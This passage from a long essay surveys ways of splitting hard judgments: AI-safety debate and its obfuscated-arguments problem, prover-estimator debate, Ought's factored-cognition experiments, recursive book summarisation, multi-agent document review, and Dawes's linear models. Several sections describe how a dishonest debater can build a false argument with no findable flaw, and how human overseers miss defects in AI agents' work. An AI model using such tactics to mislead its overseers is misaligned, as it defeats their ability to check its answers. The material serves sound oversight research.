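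Their main theorem generalises this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more, including perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will pick the debater with the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. A judge who just examines a single proposed answer and its witness can handle only problems in NP. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe the connection to real AI systems as an analogy.

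They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole image, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. But neither debater could fake a pixel, and both had information the judge lacked. For language models, however, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly when the debaters have no extra information.

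Debate also has trouble with evidence that must be weighed together. A judge who hears one line of argument may learn that a particular study is weak without learning what the other studies show. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about more complicated cases.

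*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on tests with human debaters and judges, describes a related trick. A dishonest debater can make several claims that are all true but together suggest something false, and his opponent can't expose this by disputing any one of them. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which overall answer the claims support, so that the honest debater could dispute that step. The added question makes the fit between the parts another part to check. This helps, but the judge then has to assess the whole for at least that one question.

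### A false argument with no findable flaw

In the prime-counting game, Bob knew which half to dispute because he could count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often take away this advantage by building a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false but in which neither could identify the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

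One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it has no prime factor below some large number X, and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, because knowing would help her to factor the number. If she picks one at random, he splits it again in the same way. At the end the judge checks a single small claim and almost always finds it true.

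The honest debater can offer a proof that the primality test works. The liar can then object to her proof as she objected to his, saying that it must contain an error he can't locate. In both debates, the judge sees one side saying that a long argument probably has no flaw and the other saying that it probably has one. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is harder than checking her proof. They worried more about cases from the physics questions in their tests, on topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string, where they couldn't find a general difference between the two kinds of argument.

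In their recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must also support his answer and be one that an honest debater might plausibly use. He then repeats the process for that subclaim. After many rounds he has either reached a true claim or collected enough substantial false claims to support almost anything. He doesn't know which of his claims are false, so no one can get him to reveal it.

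Honest arguments are vulnerable too. The partial trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for honest answers already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. When a conclusion depends on every one of many steps, ordinary doubt about each step is enough to make the judge reject it.

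Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws at random, or robust enough to be wrong only when it contains many flaws. They thought many important decisions have neither kind of justification, and that this problem probably limits amplification as well as debate. They also noted that an expert can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of something but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's confidence may come from experience with many earlier cases, as could well be true of a transit planner's sense that a route won't attract riders.

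### Writing out every step

One formal reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoids the problem by making the debater write down the whole argument. Its example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Expert lawyers would take too long to read every contract that an AI system drafts during training. Instead, one AI system writes out every step of its work, another names the step it thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. The second system can find the flaw because every step is written in a form that a person could have checked, and it can predict what a person would say about each one.

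Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if human judgments are consistent, the number of judgments a person must make stays constant however long the work is. The honest side also needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has an unlimited amount. So although a person reading 10 random steps out of 1,000 would almost always miss a single flaw, they can easily catch it when an opponent reads all 1,000 and points to it.

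But people's judgments vary, so the paper also treats each one as a probability. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, one system leaves out a study and estimates a three-quarters chance that people would call it clearly flawed. If the other system objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if close to three-quarters of them agree that it is flawed. Small errors in such estimates can add up. If each of 1,000 steps is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the conclusion could in the worst case be completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, K, on how many times larger the error in the conclusion can be than the error in any single judgment.

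The number of human judgments then grows with the square of K, so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. Even a constant number of judgments can be large. With K equal to 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million human ratings of the disputed step. That figure comes from a proof that isn't optimized to reduce the number of ratings, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

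The larger limitation is that somebody must be able to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer by a short calculation whose human-readable version is too long to produce. This might be true of a system that has learned to recognise good transit routes. Researchers would still like the debaters to expand only the parts of the argument that they dispute, but that brings back the problem of a flaw that nobody can find.

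### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each one is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice gains if she is right, and she gains more the larger Bob's error is.

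Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his estimate there will be off by about 0.01. Hiding the flaw protected Alice in the earlier game, but here she earns almost nothing and can't win, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

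The paper proves that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. It also proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable, with computing effort comparable to hers. His effort is comparable only if Alice divides each claim into a few subclaims, because it grows exponentially with their number. One factor in the bound on his effort is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

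Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. The conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times the highest chance for any subclaim. If an argument needs all 50 of its steps to hold, ρ is 50, so a 1 percent risk of error per step can become a risk of up to 50 percent for the conclusion. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed.

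This protects against false arguments but also rejects some true ones. An honest Alice whose only argument is a long chain of steps that all matter will lose, because the judge can't distinguish it from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, and argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. One researcher admired the formal work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive schemes. That seems right if the aim is to get useful answers to hard questions, but too pessimistic if the aim is mainly to avoid accepting false ones.

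Such chains are hard to check, and the theorem itself is an example. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

The same three, with Brown-Cohen, have since simplified the method. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides her claim and says which subclaims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a question support her when most do not, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she cites, so a random pick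 from them finds a misdescribed one at least a quarter of the time.

The chance falls with each further level of division, at a rate that depends on the rule for combining the subclaims. The table shows the results of their formula for an argument that divides each claim into 99 subclaims.

| What Alice's claim requires | Sensitivity (ρ) | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim at one level | His chance of still being on a false claim after five levels |
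|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, and she says two-thirds hold | About 4 | At least 1 in 4 | At least about 1 in 1,000 |
| A majority, and she says 50 of the 99 hold | 50 | At least 1 in 50 | At least about 1 in 300 million |
| All 99 | 99 | At least 1 in 99 | At least about 1 in 9.5 billion |

In the first row, about 3,000 repetitions would catch a false claim 95 percent of the time, while reading the whole argument would mean judging 9.5 billion final claims. The other two rows show why the rules make Alice lose if she relies on such arguments. This guarantee holds for every individual question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions.

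Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than theirs if it can only ask people for verdicts and can't use any knowledge of how they reach them. The number of questions it must ask grows in the same way as in their own procedure. Another 2026 paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, shows that the amount of a debate the judge must look at grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question, even for problems as hard as those in PSPACE. This saves the judge's time but doesn't help a debater who can't find the flaw.

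All these theorems treat a person's verdict on the smallest claims as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem what happens if the person is wrong about some of them. In tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing a logo, the smallest claim may also be no easier to judge than the whole.

The stability condition also fits some tasks better than others. A review of drug studies can remain sound despite a few bad studies, but one clash can spoil a kitchen design. Designers can make a design somewhat more stable by adding slack, such as spare buses or wider aisles, so that a mistake in one part does less damage to the rest.

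### One piece that can't be split

Wentworth raised a more basic objection to decomposition in 2022, when he wrote about plans to hand alignment research to such schemes. He accepts that many problems divide well, including production-line work and anything that a competitive market supplies from interchangeable products. But a recursive scheme has to keep dividing subproblems until the pieces are small, and if people can't divide one subproblem without missing something crucial, the whole result may be wrong. By the same error arithmetic, if a task contains 200 subproblems and each independently has a 99 percent chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is about 13 percent.

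Wentworth's critics replied that companies divide work all the time and achieve things that no individual could. He answered that a hundred people do more than one person because they put in a hundred times the hours. Schemes such as HCH depend on whether a group can succeed when no member does a large part of the thinking. Company size is weak evidence about that, since one small team may make most of a company's money while many other employees do other things. One critic conceded that extra people bring diminishing returns but said the returns are still positive.

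Another reply was that companies work badly because their members want different things. Economists attribute many of the costs of organising work to conflicting interests, which a tree of copies of one person would not have. Wentworth thought that information would still be hard to pass on, and pointed to start-ups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side but had plenty of trouble coordinating.

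Another participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted each other, but they spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They did much better once each person paid the others a set price for every small unit of infection risk, because they had needed an easy way to tell each other how their choices affected the rest of the house. This supports Wentworth, because trust alone had not solved the problem, but it also shows that a well-chosen interface can remove much of the problem.

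A project can still succeed with a piece that nobody can divide, though, if one person can do that piece whole. A city, for example, can give a planner three months with the entire network. HCH fails on such a piece because nobody in it has more than an hour, but a scheme that allows for a human remainder can handle it by making the remainder larger. Recognising the piece in time is harder. If the city instead divides the planner's question among 50 people, it will probably get 50 reasonable answers, and there may be no sign in any of them that the question should have stayed whole.

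## What happened when people each saw only one piece?

A tree of helpers who each see a small part of a problem is expensive to build out of people. Ought built some very small ones and reported the results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The task was to decide whether a claim about a film review is true. Most people can do this once they have read the review, but Ought's judges had to decide without reading it.

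### Film reviews, one step at a time

An Ought employee read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then wrote subclaims supporting the claim, true or not, and chose quotations from the review to support each subclaim. Another expert who had read the review added quotations that undermined each step.

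Each judge saw only one step, whereas a debate judge usually sees the whole exchange. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was. Ought accepted a main claim only if the judges accepted every step beneath it. This strict rule suited Ought, which cared more about rejecting false claims than about accepting every true one.

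The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 of them with true main claims, and 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step. For comparison, some participants saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with a few quotations but no subclaims. Those who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 percent for true and false claims alike. When they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

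In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
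| One step of a tree with subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Judges who each saw one step of a depth-2 tree beat the 0.51 accuracy that rejecting every claim would have given. But Ought chose the settings for combining their estimates into a verdict after seeing the data. These settings were how sceptical a judge to go by and how high that judge's estimate had to be. For each row, Ought picked the pair that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. For the depth-2 trees, that pair took nearly the lowest estimate for each step and required it to exceed 23 percent. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy would have been 0.55 and precision 0.60. The precision of 0.91 also comes from only 11 accepted claims, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to nearly 1, even without allowing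 for the fitted settings.

The experiment also didn't establish that splitting an argument further helps. Ought says its results don't show whether depth 2 differs from depth 1. Judges at the top of a depth-2 tree could read more text, up to 600 characters compared with 400 at depth 1. Ought's staff also chose claims that suited trees of this size, so the results may not apply to claims other people would want to check.

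### Evidence that wasn't there

To find out why the method failed, Ought reviewed the mistakes made under an intermediate setting, which accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For 8 of the 9 false claims, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to establish the claim, but none of them specifies what about the film the reviewer was glad to see spread, which was actually its artistic treatment of history. The expert who had read the review couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed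 only quotations as rebuttals and no sentence in the review contradicted the claim.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy for misleading combinations of claims was to ask the judge directly what the claims support. Ought's judges were answering that question and still missed the gap. Asking separately how the parts fit together therefore helps only if people notice what is missing when they answer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that people often miss defects even when they can examine the work directly. Its 36 participants oversaw AI agents that did tasks for them. They inspected the agents' output and ran tests on it, which Ought's judges could not do, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

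Other false claims passed because the evidence against them was scattered. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations calling them "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence for this was spread over perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200.

The same problem made judges reject true claims. In 6 of the 12 cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. Ought's example is a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with a series of small cruelties. She looks after an old racist at the nursing home where she works, sits in traffic behind a smoky truck, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence shows much about whether the reviewer liked the film, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable.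 Mistakes by the people who built the trees also contributed to 8 of the 12 cases.

Ought proposed letting the objecting expert make claims in her own words, which would probably have fixed the problem in the Chinese example. It also hoped that larger trees would handle cases like Ruth's. That seems less likely if a larger tree just means more quotations, each of them shorter, because the praise comes from reading the sentences together.

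The judges also disagreed widely about the same step. On most steps their average estimate was above 50 percent, even for false claims, which is why Ought got its best results by relying on the most sceptical judge. Ought suspected that its instructions were unclear and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Unclear instructions may explain part of the disagreement, but people also interpret irony and implication differently, and both are common in film reviews.

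### Ten minutes each

The same organisation had earlier tried splitting a task by time. In a relay that ran from September to November 2018, each player worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to somebody new. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs, so each required a mathematical idea and working code. A simple one is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The players shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and the website confirmed correct answers.

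The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The organisers had expected one of their players working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 48 hours amounted to 288 turns, an average of about seven turns or 72 minutes per problem, and many problems may therefore have received too little work. The organisers made no rigorous comparison and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

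One team solved a problem about prize strings, and its players quickly built on each other's work. One participant recalled making the most progress when the notes included a clear next step. A problem about prime numbers, for example, needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. At other times he opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no next step, and reading it took his whole turn.

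If a problem needs an hour of new work, and each player spends seven minutes of a ten-minute turn reading and three working, the relay takes 20 turns, or 200 minutes. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, the relay never finishes, however many people join it. Some teams anticipated this, so they labelled or struck out old notes and spent whole turns tidying the document. At least one team agreed on a plan for doing so.

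The longest chain involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, but it probably failed because of one line of code. The program recorded which digits a number contained but left out the first digit. Finding such a bug requires understanding both the problem and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. After 13 attempts, the answer to another problem was off by 0.00000001.

Relay players could look at everything but didn't have time to, while Ought's judges had time but saw only a fragment. Both did well when a step made sense on its own, but the relay players had to create such steps for each other, which took someone who understood the problem. The game's proposer expected some jobs to suit the format. For example, he thought building the visible part of an app would take him less than twice as long as usual. He doubted that any number of copies of him, working ten minutes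 each, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French. He admitted that this example was unfair, because he would also be slow at it with unlimited time.

### How much the failures count

Defenders of factored cognition can reasonably reply that these results don't show the idea is wrong. One of them said it could be right even if nobody ever got people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. He didn't expect a small number of people to manage that without extra tricks, and he didn't think Ought had expected it either. Ought had discussed ways to get much larger trees, such as having software divide the questions and storing answers for reuse. It had also chosen hard tasks, because success on them would help to show that such a system was safe.

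The scale of the experiments supports him. The idealised tree described earlier contains 111,111 people, while Ought's depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps. But if small trees were never going to solve hard problems, no experiment that an organisation could afford to run with people would count strongly against the theory. Likewise, modest accuracy on one-page film reviews is weak evidence that a huge tree could design a transit network. AI systems make larger trees affordable, and experiments with them have gone much further.

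### Summaries of summaries

In an early example, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged over 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. Human judges compared different attempts at each step and had to read only the text that went into that step. Feedback on a whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example, because somebody would have had to read the book.

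The researchers tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, paying two people to read each one. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and over 15 percent scored five. That was impressive for 2021, but the model's average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Errors accumulated from one level to the next, and people's checks did not stop them. People compared each summary only with the text directly beneath it. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get a good mark.

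The model made some mistakes because it lacked context from the surrounding text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries could miss details in mystery novels that may matter only hundreds of pages later, and feelings such as love or resentment that build up through hints too small for any chapter summary. Many of the finished summaries read like lists of events.

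Models can now read a whole novel at once, so nobody has to cut up a book for this reason any more. The hints are still a problem because they resemble Ruth's paragraph. Even if every piece is summarised accurately, the theme can be lost because it was never prominent in any one piece.

### A million correct moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had far more success with a different sort of task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When researchers had earlier asked advanced models to write out all the moves, success collapsed beyond five or six disks.

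Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate call to a small model for each move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return only the next move and the new position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because those were signs that the model had become confused. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

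Voting explains most of this. Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. A single run through the puzzle would then contain about a thousand mistakes. If errors are independent, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move, even if the wrong answers are all the same. The chance of a mistake anywhere in the puzzle is then about one in 1,000.

The calculation depends on the right answer being the most common one. If only 40 percent of voters are right and the rest agree on the same wrong answer, choosing the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right one only 23 percent of the time, worse than asking a single voter. Ought's judges, who tended to believe false claims, were sometimes in that position. Voting also assumes that answers can match exactly, as when two voters name the same disk and peg, but two good plans for a bus network will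 hardly ever be identical.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insight", which means coming up with a plan, from "execution", which means following it, and they tested only execution. They put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, which they chose in order to test reliability. In preliminary experiments, agents also proposed ways of dividing a problem and voted on the proposals. This looked promising for multiplying large numbers, but that problem also has one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such small steps, or can't be divided at any reasonable cost. In the transit example, sending out each bus according to a finished timetable is much like moving a disk, so we can learn little from the result about who should draw up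 the routes.

### Contradictions between distant pages

Splitting a document can hide errors even when the answers are clear. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted four contradictions in each of four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a licence agreement. In the agreement, for example, one section capped a payment at 200 percent and a distant section removed the cap for data breaches. Neither section was wrong on its own. Fukui compared a single AI agent that read the whole document with a system that had five agents each review a few sections and then merged their reviews into one report.

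Fukui tested ten model configurations. Nine could find most of the contradictions when one agent read everything, but all nine lost about two-thirds or more of that ability when the document was split among agents. Fukui disclosed a flaw in the study: the labels used to assign sections to agents came from an earlier project and didn't match these documents. He corrected the labels for two documents, made sure the two halves of each contradiction went to different agents, and reran one model. The single agent found 87.5 percent of the contradictions, and the five agents found 15 percent.

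The design made this result almost inevitable, because no agent knew that the others existed or could ask to see another section. Fukui concludes that better models won't solve the problem and that somebody has to see the whole. His evidence doesn't establish that, because he didn't test intermediate arrangements. For example, each agent could list the caps, deadlines and duties in its sections, and another agent could compare the lists. That would probably catch many conflicts in contracts, because lawyers know which clauses tend to clash. It would be harder to do for a novel, where nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

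Some information also got lost after an agent had noticed it. In one run, two agents answering private questions partway through the work described how the contract's clauses all favoured the same party, and one named the sections that had to be read together. The merged report mentioned none of the four contradictions and approved the team's work.

### Without an answer key

Film claims, puzzles and planted contradictions all have known answers, so researchers can tell whether dividing the work helped. Many of the tasks people would most like to divide have no known answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for the UK's AI Security Institute, focusing on research into whether an advanced AI system is safe, where people's judgments may be wrong in systematic ways. They point out that some subtasks will also need judgment,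 such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Dividing the work still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that how far this is true is an open question.

Combining the verdicts is difficult too. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20 percent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for dividing up oversight have no good way to handle such connections between papers, even when every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

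The proposed experiment would use questions that an expert can judge but a novice can't. Novices would try to answer them using different ways of dividing the work, and their answers would be checked against the expert's verdict. This would show whether dividing the work brings novices closer to experts. It would be less useful for questions such as whether a city should favour frequent buses or wide coverage, because experts can disagree about those without any of them being wrong.

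*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a selective method in which a model handles the subtasks it is confident about and people take the rest. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), two studies of combined human and AI judgment, one of them covering nine varied tasks, found that people's accuracy on their own limited the results less than how the system chose which items to send to people and how it helped them. The selective method saves human effort, but it relies on the model's confidence being a good guide to its mistakes. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, nothing in the passage would have made a model doubt that it was reading a proposal, so it could well have handled that piece without sending it to a person.

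## Does scoring the parts improve a judgment of the whole?

A teacher who has read a whole essay can give separate marks for argument, evidence and style and add them up. Her list of criteria, with its rule for combining the scores, is a *rubric*. If she gives one overall mark without scoring the parts, she makes a *holistic judgment*. She sees the whole essay either way, unlike Ought's judges, who each saw only a fragment of a review. The two methods differ only in the last step, where she reaches a verdict by arithmetic or by intuition.

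Arithmetic has usually done better than intuition at combining the scores, although intuition seems the natural choice because people who say a task needs judgment usually mean that someone has to weigh everything up. Psychologists have compared the two methods since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject.

### The admissions committee and the sum

In spring 1969, psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students admitted to their department between 1964 and 1967. The scale ran from 1, for students who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding students. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tried to predict these ratings from three numbers in the students' applications: their score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard admissions test; their undergraduate grade average;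 and a measure of how selective their college was.

The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. When Dawes put the three numbers on a common scale and added them with equal weight, the sum had a correlation of 0.48. Weights he fitted to the data did worse, reaching 0.38 on students he hadn't used for the fitting.

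The comparison with the committee is less secure than those figures suggest. The committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the 0.19 correlation, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also admitted everyone in the sample, and a judge tends to look less accurate when she is tested only on the people she favoured. Dawes's other cases don't have these particular weaknesses. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the actual outcome.

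| What people tried to predict | The judges | Formulas that copy the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 students (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
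| Later faculty ratings (the admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| The value of an ellipse, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

To copy a judge, researchers find the weights that best reproduce her verdicts and then apply them mechanically. On average the copy beat the judge in every row. The usual explanation was that the judge has a sensible policy, which the copy applies more consistently than she does. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, cite a review in which such copies were more accurate than unaided judgment in 8 of 11 comparisons.

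Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then tried random weights, fixing only the direction of each factor, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. These formulas did about as well as the copies, so the judges' weights had added almost nothing to their knowledge of which factors mattered and in which direction. Equal weights did better than both the random weights and the copies. Fitted weights beat equal ones only for the psychiatric patients, where there were about 78 cases per factor, compared with 9 for the students' grades. Dawes says fitted weights may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per factor to beat equal ones.

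His explanation is that people are good at choosing the relevant factors and rating them, but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula could predict survival from the features the doctors had coded.

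The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this literature that experts making high-stakes judgments would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and rely on a simple formula, though they add that discovering the formula takes some expertise. This is a promising way to divide up tasks that need judgment. People would pick the factors and rate them, and arithmetic would combine the ratings, which had looked like the step that most needed a human.

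### Two applicants

Dawes compares an applicant who has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, but these totals are meaningless because GRE scores run in the hundreds, so grades barely count. To put the numbers on a common scale, an admissions officer takes each one, subtracts the average for all applicants on that measure, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

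Suppose GRE scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first applicant is 1.33 standard deviations above average on the GRE and 0.80 below on grades, for a total of 0.53. The second is 0.40 above on the GRE and 0.80 above on grades, for a total of 1.20, and so ranks higher.

The officer still has to decide whom to compare the two applicants with. If this year's applicants had GRE scores with a standard deviation of only 40, the same arithmetic would give the first applicant 1.70 and the second 1.55, reversing their order even though their records and the equal weights had not changed.

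### When the weights matter

Equal weights work well because sensible sets of weights usually give similar results. Suppose one scorer counts grades double and another counts the GRE double. Dawes notes that their totals still have a correlation of 0.80 if the two factors are unrelated. If applicants with high grades also tend to have high GRE scores, the totals agree even more closely.

This breaks down when being better on one factor tends to mean being worse on another. If the correlation between the two factors is *r*, the correlation between the two scorers' totals is (4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*). The correlation between the totals falls to 0.50 at *r* = −0.5 and to zero at *r* = −0.8. Dawes limits his claim to factors without negative correlations.

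Many design problems fall outside that limit. In the town with 18 buses, for example, coverage and ridership conflict. Everyone can agree that both are good, and experts can measure both accurately, but the ranking of the networks still depends almost entirely on the weights, which is why Houston's board had to choose a percentage.

Even a well-run decomposition can hide this choice, as one of Dawes's own examples shows. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, which they said was more likely to stop an attacker from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and called in ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the questions. They asked the policymakers what mattered, and the answers came down to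 three things: stopping an attacker from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three.

The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet that scored highest stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police chief had recommended. People had argued for months over which bullet was best overall, but after the parts were scored separately, the City Council and the other parties accepted this one.

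But the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost the same, because both depended mainly on how deeply a bullet penetrates, so giving each of the three factors a third of the weight gave penetration about two thirds. Dawes also notes that only eight bullets were worth considering. For each of the rest, some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on one of them. Any weights would have picked one of the eight. Among those eight, a bullet that did better on one count did worse on the other, so the weights decided which one Denver got. Scoring the parts reliably removed the bad options, but the choice among the good ones still depended on giving penetration about two thirds of the weight, which nobody had explicitly decided to do.

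### Estimating a number from its parts

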